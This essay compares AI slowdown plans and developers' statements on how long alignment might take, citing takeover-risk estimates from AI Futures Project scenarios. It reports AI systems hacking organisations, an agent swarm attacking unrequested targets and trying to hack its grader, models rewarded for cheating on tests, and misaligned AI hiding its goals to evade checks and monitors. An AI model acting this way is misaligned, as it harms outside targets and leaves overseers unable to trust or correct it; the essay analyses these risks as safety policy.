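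Since then AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved back towards the scenario. In April 2026 it moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, largely because coding agents had improved faster than either expected. In August it added companies' revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up research to the evidence its model uses to estimate how far off the automated coder is. Its next update, in November, was titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

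All these grades concern capabilities and money. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* commented that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong. Even if every prediction about capabilities and money came true, that would not test the scenario's three months from the vote to Safer-2.

The 65 percent is mainly evidence about when takeoff starts, because it comes from a period when people still did most of the research. How long takeoff lasts depends on how strongly AI research feeds back into itself, and a late start doesn't weaken that feedback. As a rough projection, the February grading applies the 65 percent to takeoff as well, which stretches it from a year to about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At the time of the grading, Kokotajlo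 expected the automated coder in 2029, two years later than in the scenario, but still expected takeoff to last only about a year.

However, Kokotajlo and colleagues say in an appendix that they would forecast a longer takeoff if the automated coder arrived later, because if the steps up to that point prove hard, the steps after it probably will too. Lifland, who expected the automated coder in the early 2030s, estimated that takeoff would last about two years.

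If safety research slowed in proportion to the takeoff, OpenBrain's three-month pause would last about four and a half months at 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The leading company would also have less time to pause, because the February grading puts the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months, compared with three to nine in the scenario.

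## Plans compared by how long they slow AI down

The slowdown in AI 2027 lasts about three months. Two later comparisons cover plans ranging from no slowdown to about ten years of it, and estimate how much the risk of AI takeover changes across those plans.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, orders five plans by how much political will they need. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work and a slow takeoff. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and spends it on safety. Under Plan C, the leading AI company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety, then quickly hands the remaining work over to AIs, even if the handover is makeshift. Under Plan D, there is almost no slowdown, and a small team inside the company, with a little computing power, tries to extract useful research from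 the AIs and prepares for a handover that might be safe. Under Plan E, hardly anyone tries to reduce the risk. Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E.

Greenblatt later helped write AI 2040, the scenario of a ten-year delay. It uses the same letters for similar plans and recommends Plan A, which AI Futures Project describes as "the least bad plan we currently know of". Eli Lifland compared the plans in a supplement, and Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultancy's summary of the scenario, gives his figures:

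| Plan | What happens | Takeoff | Chance of no misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China slow down together, verify it and make AI research public | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra lead on safety | About 2 years (cyberattacks) or 3 (physical attacks) | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | US regulation buys time, without sabotage | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
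| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
| D | Companies race, with at least 1% of resources on safety | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |

Takeoff here means the period from the automated coder to takeover-capable AI. This is the time available, which the takeoff models give only indirectly. The figures are Lifland's medians, and each assumes that somebody attempts the plan from early 2029. A great future is less likely than a future without takeover because people could avoid an AI takeover and still end up ruled by a dictator who controls the AI. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

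### What changes besides time

The reduction in takeover risk is not proportional to the time each plan adds, which suggests that time is not all that matters. Going from Plan D to Plan C lengthens takeoff by about five weeks and makes takeover 15 percentage points less likely. Going from C to C+ adds another five months but lowers the risk by only 5 points. Plan B adds between six and eighteen months to C+ and lowers the risk by another 5 points, while Plan A adds three or four further years and lowers it by 22.

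Five weeks can't be worth three times as much as the next five months unless something else changes too, most likely how seriously the company takes the problem. A company willing to pause at all probably also gives its safety team more computing power and listens when the team objects. Greenblatt's estimates show a similar pattern. In AI 2040 he puts the risk of takeover under Plan D at 45 percent. If his 2025 estimate of 75 percent for Plan E still holds, a small safety effort removes 30 percentage points of risk without adding any time.

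The plans differ even more in resources than in length. Lifland measures computing power in H100-equivalent-years. One H100-equivalent-year is the work that an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, does in a year. Hamamoto reports that safety research gets 500,000 H100-equivalent-years under Plan D and 100 billion under Plan A. Safety researchers put in 200 years of work under Plan D and a million under Plan A.

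If Plan D lasted six years with the same effort each year, it would provide 1,200 researcher-years, about a thousandth of what Plan A provides. Nearly all the rest of the difference comes from having more people working at once. Research usually has diminishing returns, so it may be fairer to count doublings. Going from Plan D's 200 researcher-years to Plan A's million takes about twelve doublings, and the longer takeoff accounts for between two and three of them.

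Delay alone might therefore achieve much less than the table suggests. If a government stretched takeoff to six years but safety teams stayed as small as under Plan D, the table is no evidence that the chance of avoiding takeover would be anywhere near 72 percent. By the same reasoning, a company that raced but used a fifth of its computing power for safety might have a better chance than Plan D's 25 percent, since Plan D requires only 1 percent of computing power to go to safety.

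But Plan A's safety effort couldn't fit into a one-year takeoff, however strong the political will, because some of the extra resources take years to build up. AI 2040's figures imply that the world has roughly 280 million H100-equivalents when the deal begins. Even if all of them were used for safety research, reaching Plan A's 100 billion H100-equivalent-years would take more than 350 years. The plan gets there in about six because companies keep building chips throughout the slowdown, and the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034. New safety researchers also need years of training.

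### Agreement about six years, disagreement about one

AI 2040 has six authors, who worked on it together for about a year and still disagree widely about what a short slowdown would achieve. Under Plan C, Greenblatt puts the risk of misaligned takeover at about 20 percent, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Lifland and Romeo Dean at about half. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at roughly 70 percent. These estimates for a single length of takeoff differ by about 50 percentage points, about as much as Lifland's own estimate improves (47 points) when takeoff lengthens from one year under Plan D to six under Plan A.

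The spread is almost as wide under Plan D, where estimates of the risk run from Greenblatt's 45 percent to Kokotajlo's 90 percent, but under Plan A all the individual estimates are between 19 and 30 percent. The forecasters largely agree about what six years and an enormous safety effort would achieve, but disagree about whether a company could manage with roughly one year.

If Greenblatt is right to be relatively optimistic about Plan C, most of the danger comes from companies that don't try, and a pause of a few months by the leading company could remove much of it. In 2025 he concluded that people should put most of their effort into making Plans C and D go better, since the political will for the other plans may never come. By Kokotajlo's numbers, a company that pauses for a few weeks still probably loses control. Lifland's estimates, if read as a distribution of the time needed, put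 a quarter of the probability below one year and more than a quarter above six years.

These estimates can't be compared too closely, because they don't all rest on the same assumptions. Greenblatt gives Plan C a risk of about 20 percent, yet nobody in the supplement puts Plan A below 19 percent. Taken literally, those figures would mean he thinks five more years and thousands of times as much safety research barely reduce the risk, which he can hardly believe about a plan he helped to recommend. Lifland gives Plan C about 50 percent in the scenario but 60 percent in his own table. The supplement covers both clumsy and competent versions of each plan, while the scenario's figures for Plan C may assume a fairly competent one. That could also explain why Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of 7 percent for Plan A is so much lower than anything in the supplement.

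Five of the six gave odds that each plan will happen. All five consider Plan D the most likely, at 25 to 50 percent, and none gives Plan A more than 15 percent. The six-year figure is what they want, but they expect something closer to one year.

### The pause from 2035 to 2040

The slowdown in AI 2040 begins in 2029, when companies declare their chips and stop all new training, and the American and Chinese governments install devices in each other's data centres to detect any new training. Research restarts in 2030, in public and at a deliberate pace. By 2035 AI equals or surpasses the top human experts in every field. Governments then ban further gains in capability until 2040, though companies may keep building chips and running more copies of the AI.

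In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says the pause comes at that level because such AI is weak enough that humans can probably control it with fairly ordinary methods, but strong enough to do alignment research and, he expects, to let the economy double every year.

The alignment work then proceeds in stages. First, AIs from other companies supervise every AI, while specialist teams train further AIs to beat the supervision and repair the weaknesses they find. With that protection, researchers can more safely discover that their AIs are misaligned. They change the training, look inside the models and see which changes make them more honest. Kokotajlo is optimistic that a couple of years and a huge investment would produce AIs that behave well for reasons researchers understand. Nobody could guarantee that these AIs would behave well in untested situations, or that any successors they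 built would behave well. But they would be honest enough to do the harder research, such as designing AI that people can prove is safe.

Lifland's six years end at takeover-capable AI, before this work is finished, while the scenario's ten years end at superintelligence. If the automated coder arrives around 2030, takeover-capable AI arrives around 2036, early in the pause, and regulators don't trust AI enough to resume until 2040. On that reading, Plan A has an alignment gap of about four years, during which everybody depends on the supervision and the deal. The gap is shorter if the well-behaved AIs of the middle stage count as reliably aligned.

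In the scenario, the work finishes just in time, and the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if the work takes longer. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent.

### Why Kokotajlo thinks three months is too little

Kokotajlo now thinks it absurd to expect alignment to be solved in three months, though that is all the time it took in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, which he co-wrote. He thinks it will probably take more than a year. His main reason is that an AI that understands its situation and has the wrong goals may hide them until it no longer needs to, so researchers can't just test the model, see the fault and fix it. The way companies fixed their earlier products is a poor guide to fixing faults of this kind.

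He also expects the delays to add up. Several changes of method may lie between today's AI and superintelligence, with several training runs for each. If researchers have to stop and redo even a few of these runs, the total delay will soon exceed a few months. Some of the work is mundane, such as cleaning up training data. Companies train AI on programming tasks, some of which have no honest solution, so the AI gets rewarded for cheating. Fixing this would help, but companies in a race have more urgent things to do.

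Safe methods may also be less efficient. Kokotajlo imagines that neuralese, the unreadable reasoning that Agent-4 uses in AI 2027, is five times as efficient as written reasoning but breaks the alignment techniques. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, 12- to 15-fold a year, a company that stuck with readable reasoning would fall seven or eight months behind. The delay would be shorter during a takeoff, when progress is faster, but there could be several such penalties.

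His other argument is that nobody has ever solved a problem this deep in three months. That carries less weight, because all the precedents involve humans working at human speed. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast does 25 years of thinking in three months, so someone who trusts such AIs could accept the precedents and still expect alignment to be solved in that time.

The disagreement is largely about when people can trust AI to do the research. Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone. He thinks a few years might be enough if a billion aligned AIs as capable as human researchers worked at 100 times human speed. Those AIs would do more than eight billion researcher-years of work every month, thousands of times what Lifland allows for human safety researchers in the whole of Plan A. If they would still need years, a shortage of labour can't be the reason.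 They would presumably be waiting for experiments and training runs, or for humans to check the results.

Kokotajlo's estimates add up to roughly five years under good conditions, with a couple of years to get AIs that researchers can trust and a few more for those AIs to finish solving alignment. He doesn't expect those conditions. He says people would probably solve alignment under a well-run Plan A, but all things considered, he thinks they won't solve it in time.

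### If the deal collapses

Plan A requires the American and Chinese governments to start in time and continue for about eleven years. Starting in time may already be difficult. In AI 2040, the deal starts a year before AI would have automated AI research, but Kokotajlo's current median date for that automation is the end of 2028, before the deal begins. He now wishes the scenario had started with American regulation, which could begin sooner and would show China that the US is willing to make sacrifices. In Lifland's table, this would mean trying C+ first and extending it into A.

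Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, presents it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* as a minimum standard for judging politicians' proposals. According to Hamamoto, he sees going too slowly as the greatest risk, because the deal might collapse before the work is done. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades, though the last one was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. Even a deal with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year would have a 43 percent chance of collapsing within eleven years.

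If Plan A collapsed after the world had filled up with AI chips, the result would be worse than if the deal had never been made. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the plan to a city that halts a fire at its gates and then builds flammable structures to study it. Plan A restrains algorithms but lets the number of chips grow, on the grounds that a data centre can be switched off but a leaked algorithm can't be recalled. Under the plan, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks after a collapse in 2033, and less than a day after one in 2040.

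The figure for 2040 extrapolates far from a rule of thumb, and it is hard to see how anybody could train and test a series of new models in a day. But even in the two weeks, safety researchers could do almost nothing. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, and anybody who broke the deal could immediately use the algorithms it had banned.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose the risk is 15 percent if the deal holds and, to take the worst case, 100 percent if it collapses. Someone who puts the risk from racing at 90 percent, as Kokotajlo does, should still prefer the deal unless it is more than 88 percent likely to collapse. At Greenblatt's 45 percent, that threshold falls to 35 percent. If racing carries a risk of only 10 percent, perhaps because a shortage of chips would have prevented a software explosion,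 even a deal that is certain to hold would raise the risk to 15 percent. Davidson draws the same contrast but remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

AI Futures Project proposes making the build-up of chips reversible. The US would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its new ones in Canada, so that each country could seize or destroy the other's, or force the other to destroy them. The chips could also be designed to stop running unless the rival regularly renewed permission. If the deal broke down, the race would restart with about as many chips as there were before the deal.

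Davidson doubts that this would work. A few days' delay in detecting a violation could be fatal, because the explosion might already be over. If the US broke the deal, China would also have to choose between racing and retaliating, and it would lose its own data centres if it retaliated. Preventing a quick recovery would also require destroying both countries' chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The reluctance to fire first that makes nuclear deterrence work would here protect whoever cheats. Davidson suggests handing the decision to reliable AI systems, which would bomb data centres without waiting for human approval. Kokotajlo considers it very plausible that the negotiations over who could destroy which data centres would fail.

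One alternative is to stop building chips and let algorithms improve slowly instead. Davidson leans towards starting this way because governments would find it easier to allow more chips later than to destroy chips people already rely on. A serious drawback is that better algorithms are easier to steal than data centres. Another is that companies with fewer chips would have more reason to switch to efficient models whose reasoning nobody can read. A commenter from Lightcone, whose staff spent months on the scenario, responded to AI Futures Project's announcement with an estimate that heavy limits on chip supply alone could gain 15 to 30 years. Someone replied that this is among about five plans that can compete with Plan A.

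### Hidden computers

Even if both governments want the deal to last, somebody may cheat in secret. By Alexander's figures, about 1.5 percent of the world's AI chips might escape tracking, though in AI 2040 each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. The team calculates that a secret project would need more than ten years to turn such a small share into a decisive advantage, so the pause can't last forever even if the treaty does. Cheaper hardware also limits the pause, because verification stops working once somebody can train dangerous AI on the sort of computers a university owns.

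The calculation assumes that a secret project needs roughly as much computing power as an open one. One critic in the same thread thinks researchers will probably discover a far more efficient way to learn that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. Counting chips would then achieve little, and publishing AI research, as Plan A requires, would make things worse, so the critic would restrict the spread of this knowledge instead. Kokotajlo is open to this if there is enough political will, but he worries that limits on what researchers can say would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI is safe. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden breakthroughs needing much less computing power than frontier AI have been rare, and asks why Plan A would make them more common.

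The past record is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from a period when nobody had a strong reason to look for methods that work on very few chips. A government running a hidden project would have such a reason, though it would have far fewer chips for experiments than the companies that made the past discoveries.

### Whether to stop altogether

Under Plan S, an indefinite halt, governments would stop companies from making frontier AI more capable, but existing models would keep running. Lifland's table has no row for this plan, but AI Futures Project takes it seriously, and one of the scenario's authors wrote in the discussion that it "might even be better than Plan A". The rule is simple, so well-meaning regulators who aren't experts would find it harder to get wrong. Under Plan A, regulators would have to judge repeatedly, for years, whether the next step is safe, and a single bad mistake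 could be fatal.

The main argument against Plan S is that it wouldn't last. AI 2040, as quoted in *Executive summary*, predicts that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. But Plan A has to last just as long, so its supporters need a further argument, which is that a collapse would do less harm under Plan A. If governments let AI improve while they can control it, researchers can study stronger models and use them for alignment research. A halt that collapsed after several years would have produced much less of this research. Davidson counters that Plan A also leaves more chips available, which would mean less warning time after a collapse. Which plan is safer after a collapse depends on whether the extra safety research from Plan A is worth more than the extra warning time from Plan S.

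Kokotajlo adds that a halt gives a secret project time to catch up with the frontier and pass it. Under Plan A, governments could adjust the pace of the open projects to keep them ahead. Those projects would still have to go slowly, because the secret project would probably be stealing from them.

AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In about ten of them, the US and China had informally agreed on something like Plan A at the start, and those games went much better on average. In one that went badly, the players limited how much computing power companies could use for AI development and kept tightening the limit, but didn't find out what the companies used the computing power for. Few researchers could work with the AIs, and the AIs couldn't do alignment research, so not much had improved after a couple of years. A new administration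 then abandoned the limit, raced to superintelligence and lost control. Something like this happened roughly twice.

These games support the argument that a slowdown without safety progress only postpones the danger. But they are better evidence about politics than about alignment, because the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned. The games also can't show how much research a few years of access to stronger models would produce.

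Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports Plan A in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks going slower would be better if people could achieve it. Plan A and Plan S may also differ less than their names suggest. According to AI 2040, the best versions of Plan S accept that the deal will end someday. They stop AI development for several years while the world plans a safe way forward, and then continue. Plan A starts with a halt of about a year. Kokotajlo says he might switch to something like Plan S if it turned out to be more feasible and more stable.

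People who think alignment is much harder than he does want a much longer halt. In the discussion of AI 2040, one participant understood the commenter from Lightcone to prefer a halt of more than 25 years. Another reader proposed using the time to make people more intelligent, so that wiser researchers could take over the problem. One of the scenario's authors replied that making the whole population substantially more intelligent was almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely even within 60. A halt long enough for that would have to last at least three times as long as the team expects a halt to last.

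## What AI developers have said

The companies that would have to slow down have said a lot about how dangerous AI may become, but little about how long making it safe will take. When they give a number of years, it is usually a goal, and companies often set goals they aren't confident of reaching.

### OpenAI's four years

OpenAI published the clearest timetable in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), which announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years, by July 2027. OpenAI also thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. If it arrived at the end of 2029, the safety work would be finished two and a half years early, so the implied alignment gap is zero unless superintelligence arrives before July 2027.

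The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To align it, they would use other AIs to help judge work too difficult for people to evaluate. They would also search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal processes, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them. Leike said at the time that he didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, but he thought people only needed to align the next generation of AI, which could then help align the one after. The four years, like the three months in AI 2027, depend on AI doing most of the research.

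OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. The company had promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it. Since the effort OpenAI described never took place, missing the deadline would be weak evidence of how hard alignment is. The episode is better evidence of how closely a company will keep to a safety budget when it has other uses for the chips.

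OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its old deadline for working out how to align superintelligence was eight months earlier, so on these dates it would have solved alignment before it had the automated researcher.

### Anthropic's plan for running out of time

Anthropic has avoided committing to one view of how hard alignment is. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes a range of scenarios, from one in which existing methods are nearly enough to one in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe.

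Amodei came closer to giving a figure in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He expected interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he feared that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. If it arrives that early and his estimate for interpretability is right, such AI will exist for three to nine years before anyone can reliably check it.

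This is about as close as any developer has come to estimating the gap. It isn't quite the alignment gap, because Amodei was giving the earliest plausible dates for powerful AI, and finding a model's problems doesn't fix them. Anthropic also set a nearer goal of being able to detect most problems in its models by 2027. That would help, but one undetected problem could be enough for a takeover.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from the same year by alignment researcher Sam Bowman, starts from a similar mismatch. Bowman thought AI that could automate much of AI research was plausibly a couple of years away, while solving alignment definitively "could easily take many years". He didn't expect companies facing competition to be able to wait that long, so he proposed a way to manage the risk before alignment is solved. It is named after the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball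 out of the gutter.

Under this plan, a company trains a model with existing methods and then examines it in several largely independent ways. Researchers study its internal workings, try to provoke bad behaviour and monitor it after release. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, undo part of the training and try again, until the warning signs stop or they have failed so consistently that they need another plan.

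An example with invented numbers shows why Bowman wants half a dozen checks. Suppose each check misses 30 percent of dangerously misaligned models, and the misses are independent. Two checks let 9 percent through, while six let through less than 0.1 percent. If the company produces ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 61 percent with two checks and under 1 percent with six.

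But the checks may not fail independently. A model that understands how its developers test it might evade several checks with the same trick, and retraining until the warnings stop could select for a model that evades them. Bowman thinks no model at roughly human-expert level could get past half a dozen good checks at once, though he doesn't guarantee it. He expects the approach to start failing once AI reasons much better than people. He hopes that by then trustworthy human-level AIs will be doing much of the safety research.

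Bowman also wrote in 2025 that there were essentially no cases of a model turning out misaligned in a way that thorough testing before release clearly couldn't have caught. According to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced in July 2026 that Claude had hacked three organisations. The review found the break-ins only after they had happened. This makes Bowman's observation less reassuring, because a company that can recover from finding a break-in late may not be able to recover from a takeover.

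### Google DeepMind's methods for short notice

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from April 2025, gives no date for solving alignment. It considers it plausible that, by 2030, AI will match the top 1 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Because that leaves so little time, DeepMind prefers safety methods that developers can quickly add to their existing training methods, and gives less attention to research that would take many years to produce results.

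DeepMind also assumes that AI won't suddenly become much more capable after a small increase in computing power or research effort. If so, researchers can test their methods on slightly weaker models and expect the results to carry over. But the assumption doesn't limit how fast AI improves in calendar time. If AI does the research, a year's worth of effort might take a few weeks, and researchers might have only those weeks of warning that a method is about to fail.

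This approach makes sense for a company that doesn't know how long it has, but it doesn't imply any particular gap. The methods could be good enough by 2030, or they could just be the best available by then. According to the KTVU timeline, Google said in September 2026, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test of its cyber capabilities in May.

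### What an extra year or two would achieve

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). By September he wanted the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them.

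Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned AI swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would put the start of serious danger between March and September 2027, although a botnet is well short of an AI takeover.

Amodei believes a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk if it gave companies "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants companies to use the time to run their operations more carefully, work on alignment and interpretability, and test their models for longer.

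He says a year or two would help greatly, but not that it would be enough, so the figure isn't an estimate of the gap. His claim does imply that safety research can move quickly. If "greatly" means at least halving the risk, researchers must be able to halve it within a year or two. In McAleese's model, risk falls by one percentage point a year, so two years would only lower a 50 percent risk to 48 percent.

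Amodei expects faster progress because researchers finally have models worth studying. In his view, slowing down in 2023 to study the models of the time would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. If he is right, the value of an extra year depends on when it comes, and a long pause that starts too early would be partly wasted.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland disagrees with both statements in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He thinks very small risks require many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on safety research, and that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Because Amodei writes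 so little about international coordination in his second essay, Lifland infers that he is relying mainly on a slowdown within the US, though Amodei doesn't say this outright.

Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). By his figures, an American slowdown of a year or two would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too or the US extended its lead. He proposes to extend it by restricting China's access to advanced chips and making models harder to steal or copy.

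The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing called the proposal a Cold War playbook. The two countries have since agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls well short of an agreement to slow down.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough that fear of China is a weaker objection than Amodei suggests. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he complains that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely but doesn't explain why. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included every country and company. The answer would show whether Amodei objects to a pause because China might not join it, or because he thinks the extra safety isn't worth the delay.

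### OpenAI's limits without a date

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed tying limits on AI progress to safety milestones, without specifying a number of years. He wants to define the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, where a lower score means better prediction.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from about 40 to 47 percent. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and OpenAI doesn't know what will appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

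He thinks AI-driven research could bring many rapid advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, as soon as 2027. AI will probably help with alignment and monitoring too, but he doubts that this work can keep up if pretraining accelerates as much as it might. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well as models get better at noticing tests. He is much less optimistic than OpenAI was in 2023, and his view undermines Bowman's assumption that developers will be able to detect misalignment.

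Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they can monitor AI well enough, for example with a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Developers wouldn't need to know how long the safety work will take, because they would wait until it was done, whether that took months or decades. But the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

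Perplexity also fails to capture much of the progress between models. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all of that progress.

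On 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, followed with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains. If they are right, the dangerous period continues after somebody solves alignment, and may last until people are confident that they can stay in charge of something far more intelligent than themselves. Altman expects that to depend partly on how much human capabilities grow.

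Altman and Brockman also say developers should have to show their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI had already argued in September that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, should come before a frontier training run. Amodei proposes similar legislation. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but expects constant disputes over which models are dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is still so poor.

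### How much time the pauses bought

OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, for a little over two weeks in the summer of 2026. In late September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Three days after OpenAI reported that pause, news came that the company had halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

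The September pause has probably ended, at least in part. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) shows that by 18 November OpenAI had listed GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. OpenAI may have done much of the training before September, but it almost certainly evaluated the model before releasing it. OpenAI's perplexity graph also includes a stronger internal model, though its training could also predate the pause. If the release marks the end of the pause, the pause lasted about eight weeks at most.

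Amodei says Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the trained parameters) from theft. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

Lifland's model estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The delay presumably has so little effect mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. When pretraining starts, the company will have better methods than it would have had in November, so it loses little ground.

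At two or three days each, about 120 to 180 such delays would be needed to gain one extra year. But the six weeks may still be more useful than those few days suggest, because what matters for the next model is how much safety work Anthropic does before training it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the delay notes that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Lifland's comparison of plans also suggests that extra effort can matter more than extra time.

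Amodei's more ambitious proposal is a waiting period, during which a company may not use a significantly stronger model to help build the next one. He suggests an initial legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try 14 days voluntarily. Lifland's median estimates of the effect are:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
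|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The delay grows because each generation of AI arrives later and so starts helping to develop the next one later. Even so, the 60-to-90-day rule provides less than half of Amodei's extra year, and that estimate is generous because it is based on the rule covering every small improvement to a model. Regulators could lengthen the waiting period, and Amodei also wants them to block models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities. Those powers could add much more time, depending on how strictly a future agency used them.

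So far the companies have committed to less than their leaders say is necessary. Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leading American companies are so close together that this condition may seldom hold. Anthropic delayed its model anyway, which suggests that it is willing to do more than the policy requires, but a rival deciding whether to slow down too can't rely on that willingness.

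### Why companies might understate or exaggerate the gap

A company that admitted alignment would take decades would struggle to explain why it was still building frontier AI. Mowshowitz makes this point about Amodei, saying that Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if Amodei believes careful work can make the risks acceptable. This is a reason to give Amodei's optimism less weight than his warnings, though he may still be right.

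The warnings can also benefit a company, because a product that might take over the internet sounds impressive. Some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei announced the training delay 11 days after the listing. He would have had less reason to continue the warnings by then if they had only been meant to sell those shares, though Anthropic still has a share price and customers to think about.

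Limits that apply to every developer can also favour whoever is ahead when they take effect. OpenAI is proposing rules that would hold back its rivals along with itself, and it has tracked its preferred measure for years. When Altman warned about superintelligence, Landymore (2026) mocked him in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* for sounding as though somebody else ran OpenAI.

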